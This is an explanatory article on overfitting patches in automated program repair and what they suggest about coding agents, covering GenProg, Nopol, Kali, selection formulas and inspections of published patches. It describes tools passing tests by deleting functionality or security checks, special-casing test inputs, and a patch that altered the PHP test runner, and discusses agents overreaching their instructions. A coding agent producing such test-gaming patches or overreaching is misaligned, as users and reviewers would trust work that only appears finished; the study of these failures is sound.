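# Overfitting patches in automated program repair and what they predict about overreach by coding agents

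## Background: repairing programs with tests as the judge

Automated program repair tools take a faulty program and produce a code change meant to remove the fault. The field took its present shape around GenProg, a tool that four researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico first described in 2009. Most later tools kept GenProg's central design choice, which was to accept a change as a repair if the program then passes its tests. This made repair practical on ordinary software, because most projects have tests and few have a formal statement of what their code should do, but it also lets through wrong changes that pass the tests. Language-model coding agents now do much of the same work, again with tests as a guide, so the older research has a new use.

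### Bugs, tests and patches

A bug is a mistake in a program's code that makes the program behave in a way its developers did not intend. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A project's tests form its test suite, which developers rerun after each change. A patch is a change to the code, usually written as a list of lines to remove and add.

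*Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury, 2019), a review for general readers, uses a small example. A function takes a triangle's side lengths a, b and c and classifies the triangle as equilateral, isosceles, scalene or invalid. It should answer "isosceles" when any two sides are equal, but the faulty line checks whether a equals b or b *differs from* c. The function therefore calls a triangle with sides 3, 2, 2 scalene and one with sides 2, 3, 4 isosceles. The suite has six tests, and the tests for these two triangles fail. The proper fix compares all three pairs of sides.

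Suppose someone instead replaced the faulty condition with "a + b + c equals 7". The isosceles triangles in the suite have sides 2, 2, 3; 3, 2, 2; and 2, 3, 2, which each add up to 7. The scalene one adds up to 9. All six tests would pass, so the suite could not distinguish this patch from the right one, but the function would call a triangle with sides 5, 5, 8 scalene. If each side is a 32-bit integer, the suite checks only six of the function's 2^96 possible inputs, roughly 8 × 10^28.

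Real test suites are much larger, but real programs also do much more, so a finite suite can only sample their behavior. The sample is not random, because developers write tests for the cases they think of and trust whoever edits the code next to handle the rest sensibly. A program that searches for patches has no way to judge what is sensible in those untested cases unless someone builds one in.

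A test also needs a source for its expected result, which researchers call the test oracle. In the triangle example, the oracle is a person who knows some geometry. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, list other oracles, including an assertion already in the project, a reference implementation and a reviewer's judgment. They point out that running more tests samples more of the program's behaviour but does not verify that the expected results are right.

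### A run of GenProg, step by step

GenProg is a generate-and-validate tool, which means it proposes many candidate patches and accepts one that passes the test suite. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) explains the procedure with a bug in nullhttpd, a small web server. A client sends data to the server in a POST request, which includes the length of the data. The server uses this number without checking it, so an attacker can send a negative length, overflow a block of memory, and crash the server or take it over.

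The user gives GenProg the program and two kinds of tests. A failing test exposes the bug by sending the malicious request and checking whether the server is still running. Passing tests record behaviour that the patch must keep, such as delivering the server's front page.

GenProg then narrows down where to make changes by logging which statements each test executes. A statement gets a weight of 1.0 if only the failing test executes it, and 0.01 (or 0 in a stricter setting) if a passing test does too. Statements that the failing test does not execute get a weight of 0, and GenProg never edits a statement with that weight. In a simplified version of the server, this leaves mainly five lines, all handling POST requests.

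GenProg next generates candidates by keeping a population of 40 variants of the program and making random edits to the weighted statements. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another. GenProg inserts only code from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it in another. This assumption holds for nullhttpd, where another function already checks the length.

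GenProg compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes a score, the variant's fitness. With the weights that Le Goues and colleagues chose, the formula is

fitness = 1 × (originally passing tests that the variant passes) + 10 × (originally failing tests that the variant passes).

A variant that does not compile scores zero. GenProg keeps the high-scoring variants, swaps parts of their code and mutates them again, for up to ten generations. The search stops as soon as a variant passes every test. Random search leaves unnecessary edits, so GenProg then removes each edit that can be dropped without making a test fail and returns the remaining edits as the patch.

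The scoring can rank a useless program far above the original. Le Goues and colleagues describe a variant of the server that survives the malicious request because it no longer processes any requests. With a suite of one failing test and one passing test, the front-page check, the original program scores 1, the useless server scores 10 and a proper repair scores 11. Only the front-page test prevents the search from accepting the useless server. In their actual experiment, the researchers also made the failing test send an ordinary page request after the attack, so a server that had stopped answering would fail that test too.

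Other generate-and-validate tools keep the same loop but change some of its steps. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes several. RSRepair chooses purely at random from the same edits as GenProg, while AE tries candidates in a fixed order. PAR fills in ten templates based on human-written patches, and Prophet uses a statistical model of past human patches to decide which candidates to try first.

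### Tools that solve for a patch

A second family, synthesis-based repair, derives new code from the tests. *SemFix* (Nguyen, Qi and colleagues, 2013) turns the requirement that the repaired code pass the tests into a logical constraint, then solves it to obtain the code. Nopol and Angelix are later examples of synthesis-based repair.

Nopol repairs the conditions of "if" statements in Java programs and adds conditions where one is missing. As Xuan, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Nopol*, explain, it first ranks statements by a suspiciousness score:

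susp(s) = failed(s) / √(total_failed × (failed(s) + passed(s)))

Here failed(s) and passed(s) count the failing and passing tests that execute statement s, and total_failed counts all failing tests. With a single failing test, a statement that only this test executes scores 1. If three passing tests execute it too, the score drops to 0.5.

Starting from the top of the ranking, Nopol forces a condition to be true, whatever the variables hold, and reruns the failing tests. Then it does the same with false. A forced value that makes a failing test pass is an "angelic value", and it indicates what a repaired condition would have to yield in that test. (For a missing condition, Nopol skips the statement altogether and checks whether the failing tests now pass.) It then runs the whole suite and records the variables within reach of that spot. The last step is to find an expression *exp* such that

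exp(C) = O, each time any test reaches the spot,

where C stands for the recorded values and O for the required outcome. In a failing test O is the angelic value. In a passing test it is whatever the existing condition already yielded, or "true" if Nopol is adding a condition, so that the statement still runs. An off-the-shelf solver, a program that finds solutions to logical formulas, looks for the expression. Nopol offers it simple comparisons first and adds logical and arithmetic operators only if those fail.

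One of the bugs that Xuan and colleagues used is in a function that computes greatest common divisors. The code tested whether either of two integers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. But large products can overflow to 0, as 65,536 × 65,536 does in 32-bit arithmetic. Nopol replaced the condition with a separate check of each number.

Some bugs need changes in several places at once. *Angelix*, by Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, gives an example from coreutils, a collection of standard Unix commands, where a request for memory crashed the program. Angelix replaces a handful of suspicious expressions with unknowns. It then uses symbolic execution, which explores the paths the program could take for different values of the unknowns, to find combinations of values that let each test pass. In the coreutils example, one test passes only if the program skips the memory request,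 and another only if it makes the request. A solver then builds expressions that give the right values in both tests, while keeping as much of the original code as it can. The resulting patch disables an earlier assignment and makes the memory request conditional on a variable being non-zero, which has the same effect as the developers' fix.

These tools use more information about the program than GenProg's random edits do, but they still get their constraint from the tests, and it covers only the situations the tests reach. For the triangle function, the constraint would require "isosceles" for three particular triangles and "not isosceles" for a fourth. Both the correct condition and "a + b + c equals 7" satisfy it.

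### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

The 2012 GenProg paper defines a "repair" as a change that makes the program pass its tests. Later researchers needed separate terms for passing the tests and being right. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that most of the early published patches were wrong, and it used the two terms that have since become standard. A plausible patch passes every test in the suite used to judge it, while a correct patch makes the program behave as intended on all relevant inputs, tested or not.

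A patch can be plausible under one test suite and fail a broader one. A patch is correct if it makes the program do what people want, and since nobody can run every input, any claim of correctness needs evidence beyond test results. That evidence is often a comparison with the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers made. But a correct patch can look different from the reference patch and even change different lines.

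An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. It may leave some of the faulty behaviour in place (incomplete fixing) or break something that worked before (regression introduction). The name comes from machine learning, where a model can fit its training data closely and still do badly on new data. Researchers detect this by testing the model on data held out of training. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues applied this idea to repair, treating the tests that guide the search as training data and a separate suite, which the tool never uses, as held-out data.

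The comparison with machine learning is good but limited, because machine learning researchers usually judge a model by its average performance, while a correct patch has to be right on every relevant input. One failed held-out test therefore shows that a patch is wrong, provided that the test's expected result is right. Passing every held-out test only makes it more likely that the patch is correct.

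*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which looks back on GenProg after more than a decade, still describes tests as partial specifications, which some wrong program can always satisfy. It also observes that tests remain the usual way to judge patches, including in newer machine-learning work that starts from bug reports.

### What changes with a coding agent

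A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's collected files), edits the files and runs commands over many steps to complete a task. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for such agents, takes its tasks from open-source projects. The agent receives a snapshot of the repository and an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request, but not the tests that the developers added or changed when they resolved the issue.

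After the agent finishes, SWE-bench applies its patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch deals with the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has broken nothing they cover. SWE-bench counts the task as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. In the older vocabulary of program repair, a patch that resolves a task is called plausible.

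A classical repair tool starts from a failing test, whereas an agent has to work out what is wrong from a written report and find the relevant code. It can run the repository's existing tests, and it often writes a new one that reproduces the problem. Wu and colleagues describe two designs, SWE-agent and Agentless. SWE-agent gives the model commands for browsing files, editing them and running tests, and lets it choose the order of work. Agentless works in fixed stages, in which it locates the fault, repairs it, and validates the result with reproduction tests that it generates itself.

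Agents that write their own tests face a problem that GenProg did not. An agent that misreads the issue may well write a test that encodes the misreading, and its wrong patch will then pass that test. The hidden tests are a more independent check, because neither their content nor their results influence the patch. They are still a finite sample, so a wrong patch can pass them too. They can also reject a correct patch, for example because a test requires the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentioned.

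An agent's written instruction also lets people compare its work with what somebody asked for. GenProg had no instruction apart from its tests, so people could fault a plausible patch only for not doing what they intended. An agent *overreaches* when it changes or removes something that its instruction did not cover. It *underreaches* when it leaves part of the instructed work undone. Suppose the issue reports that a program rejects 29 February in leap years. An agent underreaches if it makes the program accept the date only for 2024, and overreaches if it fixes the leap-year rule but also drops support for two-digit years.

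Both failures resemble kinds of overfitting, but only loosely. An agent that fixes the rule and then renames every variable in the file has overreached, even though its patch is correct. An agent can also stay within its task and still break a distant feature with a one-line edit in the right place.

Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) titled their talk on a decade of program repair *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*. We don't yet know whether that description fits coding agents, or how well findings about tools that satisfied tests instead of intentions can predict when an agent will do more or less than its instruction asked. Like those tools, agents revise their code until tests pass, so they can produce the same wrong patches when the tests are weak. But an agent has a description of the problem and has learned from a great deal of human-written code, which may make it less likely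 to produce the crude deletions that random search finds. It can also edit any file in the project, whereas GenProg could only rearrange existing statements and Nopol could only change a condition.

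## Theory: how a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

A program with a bug usually still works on most inputs. Yu and colleagues therefore divide a program's inputs into buggy inputs, on which it behaves incorrectly, and correct inputs, on which it already does what its developers intended. A perfect patch corrects the program's behavior on every buggy input without breaking it on any correct one.

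### Incomplete fixing and regression introduction

Incomplete fixing leaves some buggy inputs unrepaired, and regression introduction breaks at least one input that the program used to handle correctly. A plausible patch repairs at least one buggy input, because it passes the test that used to fail. Any other buggy input that still gives a wrong result counts as unrepaired, even if the wrong result is new.

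Yu and colleagues name three kinds of overfitting patch. An A-overfitting patch breaks nothing that worked before but fixes the bug for only some of the inputs that trigger it, at worst only the exact input in the failing test. A B-overfitting patch fixes the bug for every input that triggers it but breaks the program on some inputs the original handled correctly. An AB-overfitting patch has both faults.

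One of their bugs comes from Commons Math, a Java library. The code multiplies two numbers and runs a block of statements if the product is zero or more, but it should run the block only if the product is above zero. The buggy inputs are those whose product is zero. The developers fixed the bug by changing `>=` to `>`. Nopol instead put the check inside a second one that requires the product to be below zero. No number meets both conditions, so the block never runs. The patch corrects the behavior when the product is zero but breaks it whenever the product is positive, which makes it a B-overfitting patch.

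All three kinds occur in practice. Yu and colleagues ran Nopol on 224 real bugs from four Java projects, and it produced plausible patches for 42 of them. The researchers then generated thousands of extra tests, taking the expected results from the developers' fixed versions. Of the 42 patches, 26 failed at least one extra test. Seven of these showed only incomplete fixing, 13 only regressions and six both. The researchers also read the 16 patches that passed every extra test and judged 14 of them wrong, including the one for Commons Math, so the number of overfitting patches was higher than the tests showed. These proportions come from a single tool that edits only conditions, so they may not hold for others.

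### An example with 100 inputs

Suppose a function takes two integers from 0 to 9, a and b, and should return their absolute difference, but it returns a − b. It is right on 55 of the 100 possible inputs and wrong on the 45 where a is smaller than b, because it returns a negative number for those.

The suite has two tests. The test (2,2) expects 0 and passes. The test (3,5) expects 2 and fails, because the function returns −2. A repair tool proposes "return b − a", which passes both tests. This patch fixes the function on all 45 inputs where it was wrong but breaks it on the 45 inputs where a is larger than b, so the function is right on 55 inputs, as many as before. Neither test has a larger than b, so the suite cannot detect the new errors.

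Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Coverage would not reveal the problem here, because the function has only one line and either test alone executes it. As Wu and colleagues point out, a test can execute a changed statement without checking the behaviour that the change affects.

Suppose a developer adds the test (5,3), which expects 2. "Return b − a" now fails, but at least two other bad patches pass all three tests. One adds a special case that returns 2 for (3,5) and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. The other returns 0 when a equals b and 2 otherwise.

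| Program | Buggy inputs repaired (of 45) | Correct inputs broken (of 55) | Inputs right (of 100) | Result with three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: a − b | – | – | 55 | Fails (3,5) |
| b − a | 45 | 45 | 55 | Fails (5,3) |
| a − b, with a special case for (3,5) | 1 | 0 | 56 | Passes, A-overfitting |
| 2 unless a equals b | 8 | 37 | 26 | Passes, AB-overfitting |
| Absolute difference | 45 | 0 | 100 | Passes, correct |

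The patch "return 2 unless a equals b" is correct only when the digits are equal or exactly 2 apart. It fixes 8 of the inputs the original function got wrong, leaves the other 37 wrong, and breaks 37 that used to work. The patched function is right on 29 fewer inputs than the original, yet it passes one more test. Adding a test for (1,4) would reject both bad patches, but a patch with two special cases would still pass.

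Counting inputs treats them all as equally important, which they rarely are. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) avoids this assumption by comparing each program's competence domain, the set of inputs on which it meets its specification. One program is strictly more correct than another if its competence domain contains all of the other's and at least one more input. By this standard, the special case for (3,5) is an improvement, because it adds one input and loses none. "Return b − a" is neither better nor worse than the original, since each is right on 45 inputs where the other is wrong.

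Diallo and colleagues argue that repair tools should check whether a candidate is more correct than the program it replaces, instead of demanding full correctness. A program with several faults may need several partial repairs, and a tool that accepts only complete ones would reject them. This is a good reason not to treat every incomplete fix as a failure. But the special case for (3,5) also counts as more correct by their definition, and few developers would want it. It leaves the program wrong on 44 of the 45 inputs that trigger the bug, and it makes the only test that had revealed the bug pass, so the tests no longer detect it.

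### Why a larger choice of patches weakens the tests

How much a test suite rules out depends on which patches a tool can write. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) shows this for a related kind of tool, which builds a program from a formal specification and a grammar (the set of expressions the tool may use). The tool proposes an expression that fits the examples it has so far. A checker then either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which the tool adds to its examples for the next round.

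Padhi and colleagues define the "potential for overfitting" as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit all the examples but violate the specification. Suppose a tool for the digit function can write only "a − b", "b − a" and "the absolute difference". With the original two tests, the potential is one, because "b − a" passes both but is wrong. After the developer adds (5,3), "b − a" fails and the potential drops to zero.

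Now suppose the tool can write any function that takes two digits and returns a digit. There are 10^100 such functions, since each of the 100 inputs can have any of ten outputs. Three tests determine three of those outputs, which leaves 10^97 functions that pass, and all but one are wrong. Even if the suite tested 99 of the 100 inputs, nine wrong functions would still pass.

Padhi and colleagues prove that adding expressions to a grammar can never reduce the potential for overfitting. They also prove that, for any number of examples too small to cover every input, a sufficiently rich grammar makes overfitting possible on some problem, no matter which examples the tool receives. But a narrow grammar may not contain the right program.

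They also looked for the effect in practice by running a tool called LoopInvGen on 180 problems and comparing successful runs on the same problem with poorer and richer grammars. In 27% of the comparisons where the richer grammar slowed the tool down, the tool also needed more rounds of counterexamples, a sign of overfitting. In 67% of them the number of rounds stayed the same, so most of the slowdowns came from having more expressions to search. On one problem, the tool reached the same solution with two grammars but needed 57 rounds with the poorer one and 88 with the richer one.

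Overfitting only slowed LoopInvGen down, because the checker rejected every wrong guess. A test-based repair tool checks its guesses only against its tests, so it returns a wrong guess that passes them as its patch.

### The chance that a passing patch is correct

Wrong patches that a tool could write do no harm if it hardly ever proposes them. A second calculation therefore looks at the candidates that a tool actually produces. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and let q be the share of *wrong* candidates that pass the tests. If correct candidates always pass, the passing candidates consist of a share p that is correct and a share (1 − p)q that is wrong. Then

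chance that a passing patch is correct = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a crude tool has p = 0.001 and the test suite has q = 0.01. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are correct and pass, but 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones also pass. Only about 9% of passing patches are therefore correct, even though the suite rejects 99% of wrong candidates.

If a much better tool produces correct candidates half the time (p = 0.5), a patch that passes the same suite is correct 99% of the time. With a weaker suite that passes a fifth of the wrong candidates (q = 0.2), that falls to 83%.

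Better generators and better test suites both help, and each can partly make up for the other. For 99% of the crude tool's accepted patches to be correct, the suite could pass only about one wrong candidate in 100,000. But as long as the tool sometimes proposes wrong patches and the suite sometimes passes them, some accepted patches will be wrong. Measured ratios of plausible to correct patches suggest that classical tools were closer to the crude tool.

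Producing more candidates does not get around this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after drawing N independent candidates and picking at random among those that pass. If s = p + (1 − p)q is the share of all candidates that pass, and correct ones always do, the chance is

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the selection formula again, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. With the crude tool's invented numbers, the chance of a correct patch is 6% with 100 candidates and 9% with either 1,000 or a million.

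Real tools fit these assumptions only roughly. GenProg, for example, builds new candidates from those that pass more tests, so its candidates are not independent and q can change during a run. A test suite can also reject correct patches. If only a share t of correct candidates passes, tp replaces p wherever p stands for correct candidates that pass, and a passing patch is less likely to be correct.

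The quality of the generator also affects q. Iyengar examined programs that 17 language models had written for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and used a larger set of tests to judge which were correct. The original tests had accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. One plausible reason is that a strong model's mistakes tend to be small, so its wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs.

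In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that a program that passes is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding because Iyengar's figures are shares of the wrong programs, whereas Stroebl and colleagues looked at the passing ones, most of which are correct if the model is good. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right on 10% of its attempts and the strong one on 90%. With Iyengar's two values of q, a passing program is then correct about 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

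One of the wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues inspected was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It also converted decimals to integers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those accepted rises with the number of attempts. Models solve easy exercises within a few tries, so the later attempts go to hard exercises, where p is low and a passing program is more often wrong. The extra attempts can do net harm, because they replace a visible failure with a wrong program that looks finished. When the harm of a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The experiments used programming exercises, not repairs, but the same reasoning applies to a repair tool that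 keeps trying until a patch passes.

### Why generated tests cannot define the fix

If weak tests cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to generate more tests automatically. Software can easily produce new inputs, but finding the right expected result for each is hard. This is known as the oracle problem.

Common test generators such as EvoSuite, which Yu and colleagues used, get around the problem by running the program as it stands and recording its output as the expected result. This works well for checking that later changes preserve the behavior of a working program. In repair, however, the program is known to be wrong on some inputs, and the generator cannot identify those inputs. Yu and colleagues give the example of an addition function that subtracts by mistake whenever its first number is 10. A test generated for 10 and 8 would require the answer 2. They call this a "bug-exposing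 test", although it passes on the faulty program and fails once someone fixes the bug.

In the digit example, a generator that covered all 100 inputs would produce 55 tests with the right expected result and 45 with a wrong one. The 55 right tests cover only inputs that the program already handled correctly, but they can still catch bad patches. For instance, the test (7,4) expects 3, so "return b − a" and "return 2 unless a equals b" both fail it. The other 45 tests cover the buggy inputs, and each expects the buggy program's output. The test (4,7) expects −3, so the correct patch fails it.

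Suppose a tool drops the generated test for (3,5), because it contradicts the developers' own test, and keeps the other 99. To pass those 99 and the developers' test, a patch must return a − b everywhere except at (3,5). The extra tests prevent every regression, but they also force the tool to produce the worst possible A-overfitting patch.

A repair tool can sometimes detect that a generated test is wrong. If the tool can write only "a − b", "b − a" and "the absolute difference", none of these returns both 2 for (3,5) and −3 for (4,7), so it can discard the generated test and keep the developers' one. A tool that can also write special cases finds a patch that passes both tests, so it has no evidence that either is wrong.

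Yu and colleagues built UnsatGuided, which discards generated tests that leave no possible patch. It reduced regressions much more reliably than it reduced incomplete fixing. They argue that the same limit applies to any synthesis-based method that strengthens its constraints with tests generated from the faulty program. Generated tests that cover the buggy inputs have the wrong expected results, so the tests with correct results add almost nothing about those inputs.

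Some failures can be recognized without knowing the correct output. A crash is usually wrong whatever the program was meant to return, so Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Program Repair*, suggest combining repair with fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs in search of failures. Tests can also check general rules, such as that an absolute difference is never negative and stays the same when the two digits are swapped. These two rules would reject "return b − a" without any worked-out answers, but they would accept "return 2 unless a equals b", which is also wrong.

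Comparing plausible patches with one another can reveal inputs for which the tests don't specify the right output. On the input (1,4), the correct patch returns 3 and "return 2 unless a equals b" returns 2. A tool can find this disagreement by itself, but to determine which output is right, if either, it needs information about what the function is for.

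## Inspections of published patches: wrong fixes and deleted functionality

A person who reads a patch can judge it using some knowledge of what the program is for, which the tests lack. By 2015, GenProg's developers had reported patches for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, and AE's developers for 54 of the same 105. The RSRepair team had reported success on all 24 of the GenProg-patched defects it tried. But Qi and colleagues searched the publications on these tools and found no systematic analysis of whether the patches were correct.

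They did their own inspection, which was possible only because the tools' developers had released their patches and test setups. They also asked repeatedly for the patches of another tool, PAR, but could not obtain them. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, reran the tests and compared the actual outputs with the correct ones. Then they read every patch that passed.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
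|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |

For RSRepair they examined only the first five patches for each defect, so a correct one could be among the rest.

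### Patches that failed their own tests

All three are generate-and-validate tools, so every published patch should at least have been plausible. Yet for 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, 14 of RSRepair's 24 and 27 of AE's 54, none of the examined patches gave correct outputs on the tests used to validate them. The patches had passed because of faults in how the tests checked the results.

Many tests checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, which is 0 by convention if it succeeded. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, a library for reading and writing TIFF images, 73 accepted any run that ended with code 0, regardless of the image it produced. GenProg had 155 accepted patches for libtiff, of which 137 produced wrong output. As far as Qi and colleagues could establish, libtiff's developers had written the test scripts.

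The setup for PHP, a programming language, had a different flaw. PHP's developers run their tests with a script written in PHP, and GenProg's test harness (the code that launches the tests and reads the results) ran this script on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore alter the program that ran its tests. The slides for the paper's conference talk, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System* (2015), reduce one accepted PHP patch to a main function that only exits with code 0. The harness also ignored the part of the result that records a crash, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as passing. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches were plausible. Together, PHP and libtiff account for all 304 of GenProg's implausible patches.

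RSRepair used the same infrastructure, and AE's results had the same pattern. A similar mistake turned up later in Arja-Kali, a Java tool. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) retested 72 patches that other researchers had published for it. Only 23 worked. Another 46 made the failing test pass but broke other tests, and Ginelli's team could not find the remaining three. Judging by its log files, the tool had checked its patches against only part of the test suite.

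### What the plausible patches removed

The patches left after excluding the harness errors did pass their tests, so they are the real evidence on overfitting. Most were still wrong, and most had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or inserting one "return" or "exit" that skips whatever follows. This was often hard to see in the code, because a patch could combine several edits whose overall effect in that program was a single deletion.

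One libtiff patch shows how a repair that deletes functionality can be accepted. A TIFF file states how many items a field contains and what type they are. The library multiplies the count by the size of one item to find how many bytes to read. In 32-bit arithmetic this product can overflow, so that 1,073,741,825 items of four bytes each appear to need only 4 bytes. To catch this, the library should divide the product by the item size and check that the result equals the count. The faulty version instead divided the count by the item size and compared the result with the product. For ten items of two bytes each, it compared 5 with 20 and rejected a harmless file.

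The developers' fix puts the two numbers in the right places. GenProg and AE deleted the overflow check, and some of their patches deleted the entire condition that contained it. Harmless images then load, so the failing test passes. No image in the test suite has a count large enough to overflow, so no test depends on the check. The faulty check did reject images with counts that large, so deleting it is a case of regression introduction. The deletion also reopens a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff, through which a remote attacker can run their own code.

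Qi and colleagues found the same sequence in fbc, a compiler, where an overcautious check prevented a buffer overflow and the patches removed the check. In other programs, the deletions disabled ordinary functions. One patched version of gzip, a compression program, could no longer decompress non-empty files. Usually, a single test exercised the defect in some feature and no other test used that feature, so a patch that removed the feature still passed the tests.

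Some deletions did less damage, such as several patches that stopped a program from releasing memory. These avoided a crash but caused a memory leak, and human developers sometimes use the same workaround. Not every wrong patch was a deletion. When a user gives gzip a hyphen in place of a file name, it should read the data that another program passes to it. AE's patch made gzip read a named file a second time instead. The test supplied the same data in the file and through the other program, so the output still matched what was expected.

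GenProg's earliest experiments, from 2009, had similar results. They covered 11 defects. The patches for nine were wrong, and the other two defects were in example programs of fewer than 30 lines. One of the wrong patches was for nullhttpd, the web server that crashed on a malicious POST request. The patch had the same effect as removing the comparison that recognises POST requests, so the patched server answered every POST request with an error message.

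### Defects that were deliberate changes

The benchmark pairs each supposedly faulty version of a program with a corrected one. Qi and colleagues concluded from the projects' histories that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality. In those cases nothing was wrong with the first version, but the developers later wanted the program to do something else.

Even GenProg's two correct patches each delete an "if" statement, as the developers' own changes do. The PHP patch removes an obsolete check, and the Python patch removes working date-handling code that the developers had decided to drop. The Python patch counts as correct because the developers made the same change, but a tool that works only from tests cannot distinguish a feature the developers no longer want from one they forgot to test.

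### Kali, a tool that can only delete

If most plausible patches amount to deletions, a tool that does nothing else should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built one and called it Kali. It ranks the program's statements by how closely the failing tests involve them and takes the top 500. It then tries three kinds of change:

- If the statement is a condition, Kali forces it to be always true or always false.
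- Kali inserts a "return" before the statement, so that the function stops there. If the function has to return a number, Kali tries 0 and −1.
- Kali removes the statement, along with any statements inside it.

This gives fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect, compared with tens of thousands for the earlier tools. Kali usually found a patch within tens of minutes. GenProg's users also had to specify which source file to repair, whereas Kali searched the whole program.

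With the corrected harness, Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3. AE matched both figures, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. Kali cannot write new logic, so its results serve as a baseline. On these defects and tests, GenProg did no better by copying and recombining code than Kali did by deleting it. This may not hold for other benchmarks, and Qi and colleagues expected deletion to succeed less often where the tests cover the faulty feature better. They also didn't recommend Kali for finding correct patches, since it found so few.

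### Rerunning GenProg with stronger tests

Qi and colleagues tested whether GenProg would find correct patches once better tests rejected the wrong ones. They repaired the harness, made the 73 weak libtiff scripts check the resulting images, and added tests that exposed each wrong patch. They then reran GenProg with every combination of defect and random seed that had produced a wrong patch.

The first rerun produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. The researchers added a test for each of the two defects and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

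They offered two explanations. One is that GenProg's search space, the set of patches it can write, contains no correct patch for these defects. A later tool with a richer search space could write correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could write only three of those patches. The other is that GenProg searches badly. Most of the defects have a single failing test, so the faulty program already passes every other test, and a candidate's score cannot rise until it passes the failing one too. Without intermediate scores to guide it, the search is close to random. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

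In the selection formula, p was at or near zero for these defects, and lowering q cannot produce a correct patch when the tool never proposes one. The stronger tests were still useful, because a developer is better off with no patch than with a gzip that cannot decompress files. The rerun gives little evidence about what stronger tests would do for a tool that proposes correct patches more often.

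### Java patches for Defects4J

The problem might have been specific to GenProg's benchmark, whose C programs had old-fashioned tests. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects with modern test suites. They used 224 bugs from four projects with about 12,000 tests in total. They ran Nopol and their own Java versions of GenProg and Kali (jGenProg and jKali), stopping each run at the first plausible patch.

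The three tools patched 47 of the 224 bugs and produced 84 patches. The researchers judged 11 of these patches, which repaired nine bugs, to be correct and 61 to be incorrect. They could not decide about the other 12.

| | jGenProg | jKali | Nopol | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 27 | 22 | 35 | 47 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

One wrong patch is for a function in Commons Math that returns an array of randomly drawn values. The function crashed when a value had a type that the array could not hold. The developers fixed this by changing the array's type. jKali instead removed the line that stores the values, so the function returns an array of the right length with no values in it. The patch passes the previously failing test because that test only asserts that the array has length 1.

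Martinez and colleagues used jKali mainly to find weak tests. If a program still passes its whole test suite after jKali removes some functionality, the suite does not specify that functionality. They classed 21 of the 47 patched bugs as "under-specified" in this sense. Where the tests seemed to specify the behaviour well, wrong patches tended to fit the test data instead. One, for example, worked only for 2 × 2 matrices because the failing test used one.

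The Java results reflect better on GenProg's method than Kali's score on the C programs does. jGenProg correctly repaired four bugs that neither of the other tools did. In one, a function call lacked an argument, and jGenProg replaced it with a complete call from elsewhere in the same class, exactly as the developers had. Reusing existing code can therefore do more than delete code, although jGenProg made only five correct repairs in 224 attempts, or about 2%.

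### How much depends on the inspector

Inspectors can show that a patch is incorrect with a test that it fails, which anyone can run. Qi and colleagues had such a test for every plausible patch they rejected, and the developers' version passes the new tests they wrote. Readers can't confirm a verdict of "correct" in the same way, because it rests on an argument that the patch behaves like the reference patch on all inputs.

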